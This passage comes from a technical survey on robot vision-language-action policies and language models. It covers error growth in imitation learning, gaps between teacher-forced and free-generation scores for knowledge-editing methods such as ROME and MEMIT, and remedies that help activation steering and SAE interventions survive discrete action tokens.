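The improvement comes from bounding the chance that a whole attempt differs from the expert's, instead of adding up a worst case for each step. OpenVLA also trains with cross-entropy, but these guarantees apply only to the policy that training produces, not to one that someone has altered afterwards.

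### Why continuous actions can be worse

The classical bound counts any difference from the expert as a mistake. This works for tokens, which a learner can match exactly. With real-valued actions, moving 10.001 millimetres instead of 10 would count as a mistake, so $\varepsilon$ would be close to 1 at every step and the bound would be useless.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this isn't just a weakness of the mathematics. They constructed control problems in which a learner's error during use is at least proportional to

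$$1.05^H \epsilon_n$$

until it reaches a fixed ceiling. Here $\epsilon_n$ measures how accurately it is possible to copy the expert on the expert's own path. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

They explain the idea with a simplified system that has one position $x_t$ and one action $u_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = \pm\rho\, x_t + u_t, \qquad \rho > 1$$

The learner doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus. If it responds to an error with the smooth rule $u_t = k x_t$, each step multiplies the error by $k+\rho$ or $k-\rho$, depending on the sign. For any $k$, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of at least $\rho$. With $\rho = 1.05$, an initial error of 0.1 millimetres could grow to 13 millimetres in 100 steps.

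The simplified system is unstable from the start, but the main result holds even when the effects of a disturbance die away with or without the expert's control. The expert never strays in a certain direction, so the demonstrations don't show how to correct an error there. The learner's own corrections can then make a stable system unstable. In simulation, the ordinary learned policy got worse during use while its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Taking no action eventually did better than any of the learned policies.

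This result assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions, that its policy is smooth and uses only the current state, and that any randomness is the same in every state. The researchers also designed the problems to be worst cases. If the demonstrations cover enough of the surrounding situations, simple imitation avoids the exponential growth.

Converting actions to bins doesn't automatically solve the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the resulting rounding error can itself grow exponentially. Cao and Xie identify conditions that prevent this. The system must damp disturbances, and the policy must be smooth in the sense that similar situations lead to similar probabilities for each action. For a random expert, the loss is then at most of order

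$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}} + H^2\varepsilon_q$$

where $\varepsilon_q$ is the average error from converting an action to a token. This grows with the square of the task length instead of exponentially.

Evenly spaced bins also have an advantage over codes learned by a neural network. If similar situations call for similar movements, binning keeps those movements close together. A learned code may be accurate on the expert's path but assign a slightly different movement to a distant code. Cao and Xie construct a case in which this loses a fixed share of the total reward, however small the average conversion error.

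The smoothness condition also helps explain why it matters how far a flip moves a token from its original bin. OpenVLA's bins are narrow, so $\varepsilon_q$ is small in normal use. An intervention that sends similar images to distant bins breaks the condition, so the bound no longer applies.

### What action chunks change

A policy that executes actions in chunks doesn't react to its own errors until the chunk ends, which interrupts the feedback loop through the world. In a stable system, those errors have time to shrink. When Simchowitz and colleagues had a policy execute four or eight actions at a time in their difficult problem, its error no longer grew exponentially. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks guarantee stable behaviour if the system is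 stable without feedback. It also shows that adding noise to some demonstrations helps, because the expert then demonstrates how to correct errors.

If the system is unstable, chunks may not help. Simchowitz and colleagues found unstable systems in which no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error.

This theory gives another reason why chunking, rather than continuous outputs, might help $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA-OFT tolerate reconstruction errors. But a robot arm in LIBERO may not meet the stability condition. Its commands are relative movements, so an error in position normally stays the same size until the policy corrects it, and errors within a chunk can add up. Errors during contact are worse, because a dropped or overturned object won't return to its place while the chunk finishes.

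## Edited facts under teacher forcing and in free generation

Knowledge editing changes a language model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Published success rates are often close to 100%, but they fall by about half when the model writes the answer itself. Sometimes the edit makes the new answer more likely without making it the top choice, just as a steering vector can shift token scores by less than the margin needed to change the output. Other failures come from what the model writes after the answer, or from damage that builds up over many edits.

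### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). A GPT model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", and ROME can change this to "Paris". ROME edits the output matrix $W$ of one feed-forward block in the middle of the network. When the model reads the last token of "Space Needle", the activations of the block's neurons form a key vector $k_*$, and the block adds $Wk_*$ to the residual stream.

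The edit has three steps:

1. Compute $k_*$ as an average over 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name.
2. Search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes "Paris" as likely as possible after the prompt. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that the key $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

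Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in Wikipedia text, and including it minimizes the squared change in the block's output for ordinary keys. The search in step 2 raises the probability of the new answer but doesn't require that answer to become the top choice.

### Beating the old answer without being the top choice

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts they wrote for the test. An edit passed if the new answer became more probable than the old one. ROME's edits passed in 100.0% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 99.9% on the larger GPT-J.

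Like the multiple-choice scores for steering, this test ignores every other possible answer. Suppose that after an edit, the model gives "London" a probability of 30%, "Paris" 20% and "Seattle" 5%. The edit passes because "Paris" is more likely than "Seattle", but greedy decoding outputs "London". The margin between "London" and "Paris" is $\ln(30/20) \approx 0.41$, so a slightly stronger edit would have changed the output.

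On the exact prompts that ROME edited in GPT-2 XL, a third answer was probably rarely the most probable one, because the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on average. On paraphrased prompts, the new answer was still more probable than the old one in 96.4% of cases, but the average gap was only 62.7 points, which leaves more room for a third answer to be more probable than both.

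*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) scored the same edits in three ways. The researchers edited GPT-J in batches of 16 facts with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts and several layers, and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. For comparison, they put the new facts in the prompt without changing the weights.

| Test on CounterFact | Unedited | MEMIT | LoRA | Facts in the prompt |
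|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer more probable than the alternative | 61.4% | 86.6% | 68.8% | 79.4% |
| Share of answer tokens that are the top choice | 9.5% | 31.2% | 35.6% | 39.1% |
| Answer appears in 20 generated tokens | 20.0% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 51.1% |

MEMIT scored highest when the test compared probabilities, but lowest of the three edited versions when the answer had to be the top choice. The unedited model scored above zero partly because some prompts are about other subjects, whose answers should stay the same.

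The stricter tests have flaws too. After "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", one edited model wrote "the Italian Parliament", a sensible continuation that doesn't start with the expected answer, "Rome". The model later wrote that De Gasperi was born in Rome, so a search of the text for "Rome" counted the output as correct. Still, such searches matched human ratings about 90% of the time when the model generated 24 tokens.

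Comparing the two probabilities remains common. *AlphaEdit* (2024), *HiEdit* (2026) and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) all use it to measure success on CounterFact.

### When the correct earlier tokens hide a mistake

Answers with several tokens create another problem. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, illustrate it with the question "Who wrote the song 'If I Were a Boy'?" and the target answer "BC Jean and Toby Gad". Treating each word as one token, teacher forcing tests the edited model five times:

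| Answer so far, supplied by the test | Model's top choice | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Beyoncé | BC |
| BC | Jean | Jean |
| BC Jean | is | and |
| BC Jean and | Toby | Toby |
| BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad |

The model gets three of the five words right, so it scores 60%. But when it has to continue from its own first word, it incorrectly writes "Beyoncé is the writer".

The later words in an answer are easy to predict once the earlier ones are known. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation of "Massachusetts" whatever the question. They tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard editing dataset. Under teacher forcing, the model ranked the correct token first 37.6% of the time on questions where its own answer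 disagreed with the dataset, and 40.6% of the time where its answer agreed. This score therefore barely distinguishes facts the model knows from facts it doesn't.

Teacher forcing would be less misleading if a test required every target token to be correct. With greedy decoding, a model writes the whole target if and only if each target token is its top choice after the correct earlier ones, so the teacher-forced test would agree with free generation up to the end of the target. Scores are inflated by counting correct tokens after the first mistake and by ignoring what the model writes after the target.

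### How far the scores fall

Yang and colleagues compared the usual protocol with free generation for six editing methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tested these four:

- FT-M fine-tunes the model on the new answer.
- MEND trains a second network to turn gradients into weight changes.
- GRACE stores edits in a separate lookup table.
- WISE keeps edits in a second memory and decides for each question which memory to use.

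The experiments used 10,000 cases each from ZsRE and CounterFact, and a third dataset, QAEdit, built for the study from 19,249 ordinary quiz and search questions. The QAEdit edits covered only answers the model had originally got wrong. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model.

The usual protocol presents the bare question, supplies the correct earlier tokens, stops at the target's length and counts matching tokens. In the free-generation test, the model received a short instruction with the question and wrote until it reached a normal stopping point. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the answer. The averages cover every combination of model and method except MEND on Llama-3-8B, which were incompatible:

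| Dataset | Edited question, usual protocol | Edited question, free generation | Paraphrase, usual protocol | Paraphrase, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% | 40.5% | 28.3% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% | 77.9% | 35.1% |

The averages combine methods with very different scores. In free generation, GRACE never exceeded 4% on edited questions, while ROME scored between 55.5% and 87.7%. Without GRACE and WISE, the QAEdit average would be 56%.

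### How much comes from teacher forcing and how much from cutting the answer

To find the causes, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table shows ROME and the average of the five methods that work with this model:

| Test | ROME, bare question | Average, bare question | ROME, with instruction | Average, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
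| Correct earlier tokens supplied | 98.5% | 97.1% | 93.0% | 80.5% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 96.7% | 93.1% | 85.1% | 61.3% |
| Same text, judged as a whole answer | 95.4% | 90.6% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| No cut at the target's length | 47.8% | 29.8% | 55.6% | 34.4% |

With the instruction in the prompt, removing teacher forcing lowers the average by 19 points, and letting the answer run past the target's length lowers it by another 20. Adding the instruction lowers it by 17 points, and judging whole answers lowers it by 7. With the bare question, removing teacher forcing lowers the average by only 4 points, while letting the answer run past the target's length lowers it by 61. The effects of teacher forcing and answer length therefore depend heavily on the prompt. Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most serious flaw, but they count the length as part of it, because supplying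 the answer also reveals where it ends.

These results give a rough estimate of how much discretization can explain. With the instruction, ROME's output matched the target exactly, up to the target's length, on 78.3% of questions. On the other 22%, the model output a different token in at least one position. In some of these cases, the edit may have raised the target token's logit to just below the highest one. Measuring the logits would show how many.

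GRACE seems to fail for a different reason. With the instruction, it scored 41.2% even when the test supplied the correct tokens, close to what Liu and colleagues found for facts a model hadn't learned. The instruction probably changed the activations so much that GRACE no longer retrieved the stored edit. In that case, the edit would have had no effect for the argmax to hide.

### Right answers that go wrong afterwards

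Many models produced the correct answer and then kept writing. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". FT-M answered every bare question correctly when only the output up to the target's length was counted, but only 20.2% of its full outputs passed. ROME's training objective rewards the answer's tokens but not stopping after them, which may explain part of its drop.

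The edited tokens did become the top choices, so discretization doesn't explain these failures. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) accepts that teacher forcing inflates scores, but notes that targets usually have fewer than five tokens while free-generation tests often allow 512. A limit that long gives a model many chances to spoil a short correct answer by adding to it. Whether this matters depends on how the output is used, since software could cut off a repeated name but couldn't easily repair a contradiction.

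Some models also state the edited fact, then retract it and answer from their original knowledge, as in an output described in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026). This fits the argument in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* that many edits make a model imitate the target output without replacing its earlier belief.

### Newer methods in free generation

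Several newer methods do much better on the exact prompts they edit. *KLOD* (2026) reports a free-generation test on 500 CounterFact cases after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best methods reproduced the new answer exactly in 99.6% to 99.8% of cases. One was a version of ordinary fine-tuning, which *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) found competitive when it trains on edits in mini-batches instead of one at a time. A strong enough edit can therefore still change the output when the model has to choose discrete tokens, but the same methods scored only 48% to 62% on paraphrases.

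Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EtCon*, blame the use of teacher forcing during editing. They therefore added a second stage of training in which the edited model writes whole answers and receives a reward for reaching the new fact. On ZsRE, success in free generation changed as follows:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before second stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.8% | 5.2% |
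| FT-M | 16.6% | 62.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 50.4% |

The second stage did little without an edit, so it mostly built on changes the edits had already made. This kind of training can reinforce an answer only if the model sometimes produces it. The edits had probably made the new answer likely enough to appear in some samples, but not to be the usual output. The reward also favoured concise answers, so some of the gain may have come from the model learning to stop.

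### Damage after many edits

Single edits usually do little measurable harm to other facts. After one ROME edit to Llama-3-8B, Yang and colleagues measured a free-generation score of 92.0% on unrelated QAEdit questions. Such scores may understate the harm, since Liu and colleagues found that standard tests of unrelated knowledge often miss changes in a model's behaviour. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also found that single edits consistently increase a model's uncertainty.

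After Yang and colleagues used ROME to make 1,000 edits in sequence to Llama-3-8B, the edits' success rate fell to 0.1% in free generation and 3.4% under the usual protocol. The model's score on unrelated questions fell to zero in free generation. An unedited model can predict over a third of the tokens in answers it doesn't know, so a score of 3.4% suggests that the edited model had lost much of its general ability to predict text. Changing how it selects tokens would not restore that ability.

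Later methods try to limit this damage. AlphaEdit restricts each weight change to directions that should have little effect on existing knowledge. GLIME, which Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, introduced, adds three safeguards. It repeats some earlier edits during training, keeps new weight changes away from directions that earlier edits used, and trains the model to prefer better responses to unrelated prompts. They tested these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after a long series of edits from the MQuAKE dataset:

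| Method | Edited facts, teacher forcing | Edited facts, free generation | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | Not applicable | Not applicable | 53.2% |
| MEMIT | 4.4% | 1.4% | 18.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 60.4% | 48.1% |
| GLIME | 93.7% | 83.0% | 48.6% |

MEMIT failed both tests because it had damaged the whole model. AlphaEdit left the model mostly intact but still lost 31 points in free generation, and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct its score fell from 98.6% to 20.1%. Discretization, or the errors that follow a wrong first token, could matter most in these cases.

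Free generation sometimes gives a higher score than teacher forcing. On paraphrased questions, AlphaEdit scored 49.7% under teacher forcing and 51.4% in free generation on the Llama model, possibly because free text allows more ways to express an answer.

Most of GLIME's advantage on edited facts came from retaining earlier edits. Without the repeated edits, its free-generation score fell from 83.0% to 65.7%. Without the preference training, the score fell by only 0.4 points, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts dropped from 63.3% to 1.4%.

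## Ways to make interventions survive discrete outputs

An intervention can fail because it damages the activations, or because a useful change is too small to alter the chosen token. Researchers can respond by changing the intervention or by changing how the model produces its output. Only some of these remedies have evidence from interventions on policies that output tokens:

| Remedy | Extra training | Tests under interventions |
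|---|---|---|
| Residual write-back | None beyond the SAE | OpenVLA's last layer and several continuous policies |
| SAE trained on the output | A new SAE | None known in robot policies |
| Smallest-change controller | A linear readout | Full tasks only on a continuous policy |
| Strength adjusted by feedback | None, or one controller per task | Full tasks on OpenVLA |
| Continuous head | The policy | Several policies, with mixed results |
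| Averaging over bins | None | None known |
| Decoder that revises tokens | The policy | None known |
| Inserting action tokens | None | Full tasks on $\pi_0$-FAST, with a person guiding the robot |

### Keeping the reconstruction error out

Residual write-back adds only the edit to the original activation. Grant and colleagues compared it with replacement write-back using mean-pooled SAEs, with one matched test per policy:

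| Policy | Success, replacement | Success, residual |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 2.0% | 82.0% |
| X-VLA | 3.3% | 100.0% |

For the same edit, the two methods differ at position $t$ by

$$h_t - \mathrm{Dec}(z) = (h_t - \bar h) + (\bar h - \mathrm{Dec}(z))$$

The first bracket is the difference between this position and the average, and the second is the SAE's error in reconstructing the average. Replacement write-back loses both. If the two OFT runs used the same edit, the entire 73.3-point gain comes from keeping this information in the model.

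The edit accounts for any remaining gap between 73.3% and OFT's normal success rate. Grant and colleagues don't report which edit they used in this test or OFT's normal success rate on it. If the normal rate was close to OFT's overall 95.4%, the edit lowered success by about 22 percentage points. A rate of 73.3% is consistent with 22 successes in 30 attempts. If that was the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 86%.

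A high success rate under residual write-back doesn't show that the SAE is good, because even a useless SAE would achieve one if no features were edited. X-VLA's 100% success rate could also mean that the edit was too weak to have an effect.

The choice of write-back can matter even for per-token SAEs, although Grant and colleagues write that it makes no difference because these SAEs involve no pooling. Per-token reconstructions lowered OFT's success from 95.4% to 80.1%, and with no edit, residual write-back would remove that loss.

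For token outputs, the evidence comes from OpenVLA's last layer, where Jin and colleagues' random-feature edits were harmless even though SAE reconstruction halved the success rate. They did not test such edits at earlier layers, where reconstruction almost always made the task fail. That test would need only the SAEs they already have.

Residual write-back doesn't make the edit itself safe. Removing one top feature from $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert this way still reduced success to almost zero.

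### Training the SAE on the model's output

Standard SAE training penalises long reconstruction errors, but a shorter error can do more harm. In the earlier two-token example, the change $(-0.25, 0.25)$ flipped the choice of token, while $(0.5, 0.5)$ left the probabilities unchanged. As reconstruction errors, these would have squared lengths of 0.125 and 0.5, so training on reconstruction alone would favour the SAE whose error flips the choice.

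An output-trained SAE adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions:

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid \hat h)\big)$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the output probabilities move. In the example, the divergence is about 0.031 for the error that flips the choice and zero for the other error. With a large enough $\lambda$, training favours the SAE that preserves the output.

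This should help most where an SAE captures nearly all the variance but loses a few details that the policy needs, as may happen in OpenVLA's middle layers. However, every training step has to run the rest of the network and compute gradients through it. The SAE could also learn to produce the right output in a different way from the original model, which would make its features less useful for explaining that model.

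For action tokens, the KL penalty ignores the distance between bins, as OpenVLA's training loss does. A penalty on the expected distance would fit the task better. Neither penalty would guarantee success in closed loop, because the recorded images used for training don't show the unfamiliar positions that follow an error.

### The smallest change that reaches a target

A steering vector of fixed length pushes equally hard whether or not the model needs it. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead compute the smallest change that brings a prediction within set limits. They first train a linear readout on labelled examples. It predicts a property of the movement, such as how high the arm will lift, from the average activation $x$ over all token positions:

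$$\hat\xi = W \cdot x + b$$

If the prediction exceeds the upper limit $\xi_{\max}$, the controller adds the same vector at every position:

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

For example, suppose $W = (3, 4)$, the prediction is 0.9 and the limit is 0.4. Then $u = (-0.06, -0.08)$, which has length 0.1 and lowers the prediction by 0.5. If the prediction is already within the limits, the controller adds nothing.

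If the readout were the difference between two logits, the formula would give the smallest change that flips the token, which is again the margin divided by $\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert$. A controller could therefore target the margin directly. Buurmeijer and colleagues instead target the predicted movement, so a change that meets their target may still leave a tokenized policy's top token unchanged.

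Pushing harder along the readout directions $W$ at one layer gradually changed the average movement command in both $\pi_0$-FAST and its continuous counterpart $\pi_0$. Individual tokens may still have changed abruptly, because the averages covered 50 LIBERO episodes and an average can rise smoothly as more tokens flip. The gripper command, which has only two values, responded less regularly. These tests did not include the full controller.

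The closed-loop tests used only $\pi_{0.5}$. They compared the controller with an edited prompt and with Häon and colleagues' method of clamping neurons:

| Preferred behaviour | No edit | Edited prompt | Clamped neurons | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
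| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Each simulated percentage comes from 100 attempts and each physical one from 50. In the last two tests, the robot only had to pick up the chosen object, not finish using the blender or oven.

The controller added about 1% to the computing time, but it needs labelled data for every property. For simple limits on height, it is easier to clip the commanded movement, which Buurmeijer and colleagues also tried and which worked well. Clipping acts after the model has chosen its output, so it would work the same way with tokens, but it can't be used to control which object a robot chooses.

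### Early or late layers

Edits to late layers are more predictable because few layers remain to amplify or cancel them, but they may not change outcomes that earlier layers have already determined. For example, an edit to the last layer can change the next token's logits but not how earlier layers processed the instruction.

Grant and colleagues found such a limit in $\pi_{0.5}$. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler, then added a direction that represented the missing instruction. Adding it at layer 2 of PaliGemma made the robot complete the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 6 of 150 for a random direction. It also worked at layer 5 but failed in a pilot test at layers 9 and 13, probably because the model had already used the instruction by then.

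Early edits don't always work either. OpenVLA-OFT has continuous output, but a similar edit at layer 4 or 12 succeeded in only 2 of 24 attempts, while the real instruction succeeded in all 24.

Buurmeijer and colleagues found that a fixed push had less effect in later layers, partly because the activation vectors there were longer. A push of length 5 at right angles to a vector of length 20 turns it by 14 degrees, but turns a vector of length 100 by only 3 degrees. To compare layers fairly, researchers should scale each push to the length of the activations in that layer.

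The best layer to steer therefore depends on the behaviour. Late layers seem suitable for making an arm move higher or keeping a gripper open, and early layers for changing which object the robot picks up.

### Adjusting the strength during a task

A fixed strength can't follow OpenVLA's changing margins. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, adjusted the strength at every step. They measured the gap $e_t$ between the robot's height or speed and a target, then computed the value $\alpha_t$ at which to clamp ten neurons:

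$$\alpha_t = K_P e_t + K_I \sum_{s \le t} e_s + K_D (e_t - e_{t-1})$$

This is a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering. Its three terms respond to the current gap, the accumulated gap and how fast the gap is changing. The accumulated gap is especially useful with token outputs because it keeps growing while the model outputs the same tokens, until the push is strong enough to change one. With Babu and colleagues' settings, a constant gap of 10 centimetres gives a strength of 0.45 at the first step and 1.4 after 20 steps. But the first change may be a large jump, so the controller can overshoot.

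They also trained a second controller by reinforcement learning (RL). It sets a separate strength for each neuron, and its reward combines the height or speed with completing the task. The table averages their LIBERO results over the four suites:

| Clamping strength | Height | Success, height test | Speed (cm/s) | Success, speed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 | 71.4% |
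| Fixed at 5 | 0.79 m | 70.8% | 14.4 | 71.6% |
| Fixed at 10 | 0.79 m | 71.3% | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| Fixed at 20 | 0.76 m | 27.4% | 12.3 | 1.9% |
| PID | 0.79 m | 71.0% | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| RL | 0.79 m | 73.9% | 14.2 | 76.1% |

Both controllers avoided the collapse that came with a fixed strength of 20, but they barely changed the robot's height or speed. A fixed strength of 5 did about as well as PID on every measure. These results therefore don't show that feedback made steering effective on LIBERO.

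The choice of neurons may explain the small effect. The ten neurons came from a search for words including "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the PID controller applied the same strength to all of them, so pushes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The RL controller was rewarded for completing the task, so it may have had a higher success rate because it could learn to use the neurons to help the robot succeed.

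Häon and colleagues did not report success rates for their clamping tests on OpenVLA, but these results show that a strength of 20 can make the robot fail almost every task.

The evidence for feedback is better on simulated pick-and-place tasks based on BridgeData V2, again with OpenVLA:

| Clamping strength | Speed (cm/s) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 16.9 | 40.0% |
| Fixed at 20 | 25.2 | 14.9% |
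| PID | 18.9 | 45.8% |
| RL | 21.4 | 48.9% |

The RL controller made the arm 26% faster while success rose by 9 points. Height is harder to judge on these tasks because Babu and colleagues report only the height above a threshold summed over time, so longer attempts can score higher even if the arm stays lower. On X-VLA, for instance, a fixed strength of 20 lowered the average height from 1.041 to 1.020 metres but raised this total from 162 to 627, probably because failed attempts ran longer.

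The RL controller's main drawback is that it needs separate training for every task. It also succeeded more often when training started from the PID controller's settings (75%) than from random settings (65%).

A feedback controller that slowly raises the steering strength may also have to pass through a range where the robot does neither task well. Grant and colleagues mixed activations from another task into $\pi_{0.5}$ in different proportions, with 35 attempts at each. At 25%, success on the original task fell from 97% to 54%, but only 4 attempts followed the other task, compared with 34 at 50%.

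### Continuous heads and their starting noise

A continuous head removes the margins between tokens. The main evidence that this helps is that OpenVLA-OFT tolerates SAE reconstructions, although parallel decoding and action chunks could also explain this. Switching to a continuous head requires retraining the policy and gives up the protection that margins can provide. That protection may be why OpenVLA tolerated Jin and colleagues' small edits better than $\pi_{0.5}$ did.

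Shiba (2026), in *The Compression Gap*, offers indirect support for continuous outputs. Replacing a weak vision encoder with a stronger one raised the success rate of a continuous policy by 21 and 26 points at two model sizes. For a policy with learned action tokens, the gains were 4 and 10 points. Shiba's explanation is that the tokens can't carry the extra information. Each chunk of 32 actions has eight tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, or at most

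$$8 \log_2 1000 \approx 80 \text{ bits}$$

That is 2.5 bits per action, while OpenVLA's seven tokens can carry 56, so the same limit is unlikely to affect OpenVLA. Shiba also changed the vision encoder, not the activations of a trained policy, so the experiment doesn't show how either output responds to interventions.

Flow-matching heads create a problem of their own when researchers copy activations between runs. The head starts from random noise $A^0$ and adds a series of steps. If the copied activations fully determine those steps, the new run adds exactly what the source run added:

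$$A^1_{\text{new}} = A^0_{\text{new}} + (A^1_{\text{source}} - A^0_{\text{source}}) = A^1_{\text{source}} + (A^0_{\text{new}} - A^0_{\text{source}})$$

The robot receives the source action plus the difference between the two noise samples. The head can't remove this difference because the copied activations no longer depend on the current state of the chunk. Reusing the source run's noise makes the difference zero.

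Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation, where the new action was identical to the source action when the noise matched. With two fresh noise samples, the errors had lengths of 2.18 and 3.73, compared with 1.03 for the action. On a physical arm, unmatched noise weakened the effect of copying and made the gripper commands too large.

Their main simulated experiments did not match the noise. $\pi_{0.5}$ still followed the copied task in almost every episode, but that measure compares the direction of movement, so the commands could still have been inaccurate. The noise may have caused some of the failed tasks.

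### Averaging over bins

A tokenized policy could also produce a nearly continuous output without retraining. Instead of executing the most likely bin, the robot would execute the average of all the bins, weighted by their probabilities:

$$a = \sum_k p_k c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the movement that bin $k$ stands for. This works well when the probabilities form a single peak. If bins 136, 137 and 138 have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the average is 137, and a small change in the logits moves it by a fraction of a bin.

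It can fail badly when there are two peaks. Suppose an obstacle is directly in front of the hand, and the policy gives a probability of 55% to bin 60, which passes on the left, and 45% to bin 196, which passes on the right. The average is

$$0.55 \times 60 + 0.45 \times 196 \approx 121$$

Bin 128 would move the hand almost straight towards the obstacle. On the scale assumed earlier, either good choice moves the hand 27 millimetres to one side, while the average moves it less than 3 millimetres.

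The same example shows why averaging is attractive for interventions. The margin between the peaks is $\ln(55/45) \approx 0.20$. A push just above that makes argmax decoding jump from bin 60 to bin 196, a change of 53 millimetres, but moves the average by only about 7 bins, or 2.7 millimetres. Averaging avoids the rare large jump between two good actions, but its steady output may be bad all the time.

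A compromise would be to average only over the bins near the top one. This would smooth small changes in the output and avoid useless values between peaks, but the output could still jump from one peak to another. The gripper command should still come from the top bin alone, because a half-closed gripper may not hold anything.

OpenVLA also complicates averaging because each token is an input to the next. The policy would have to round the average to a bin or pass on the original top token, and the later tokens might then not match the executed movement. Averaging makes no sense for $\pi_0$-FAST, because its neighbouring token numbers don't represent similar movements. No published work seems to have tested bin averaging under interventions, but testing it on OpenVLA would need only a small change to the decoding code.

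### Decoders that revise their tokens

OpenVLA can't go back to a token once it has chosen it. Discrete diffusion policies work differently. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *BlockVLA*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The policy starts with every action token masked.
2. It predicts all the masked tokens at once.
3. It keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and masks the others again.
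4. It repeats the process, using the kept tokens as context.

If an intervention leaves two bins nearly tied, the policy can choose between them after decoding the other tokens, which could prevent some flips from spreading. This doesn't help when the intervention gives a wrong token high confidence, because the policy keeps that token and conditions the rest of the action on it. The intervention also acts in every decoding round, so if it consistently shifts the output in the same direction, it could produce the same error each time.

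BlockVLA builds on OpenVLA's network and uses the same 256 bins. It revises the tokens in one block of an action sequence, then locks them and moves to the next block. With limited training, it succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO attempts, compared with 83.2% for an earlier discrete diffusion policy, and ran 3.3 times as fast. These figures measure ordinary performance. Because BlockVLA shares so much with OpenVLA, inserting SAEs into it would help show whether revising tokens makes a policy more robust.

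DFM-VLA, another 2026 policy, refines its action tokens through discrete flow matching. Grant and colleagues suggest that their methods could apply to it but leave this to future work. So far, the argument that revisable tokens help interventions survive is based only on how the decoders work.

### Inserting action tokens directly

Researchers can also bypass the margins by choosing some of the tokens directly. Chan and Kao (2026) do this with Token Steering, the method in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*. A person presses a key for one of six directions, the system converts it into action tokens, and $\pi_0$-FAST continues from them. The model's activations change only because it reads different tokens.

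The method relies on $\pi_0$-FAST's frequency-based tokens. Each chunk has ten time steps and eight dimensions, one for each of the arm's seven joints and one for the gripper. The tokenizer converts the ten values $A_t$ in each dimension into frequency components:

$$\hat A_k = \sum_{t=0}^{9} A_t \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{10}\left(t + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right)$$

It then rounds the components, lists them from low to high frequency and compresses the list into tokens. A key press commands a constant velocity $a$, so $\hat A_0 = 10a$ and all the other components are zero. Because the only nonzero component comes first in the list, inserting the first few tokens is enough to convey the whole command.

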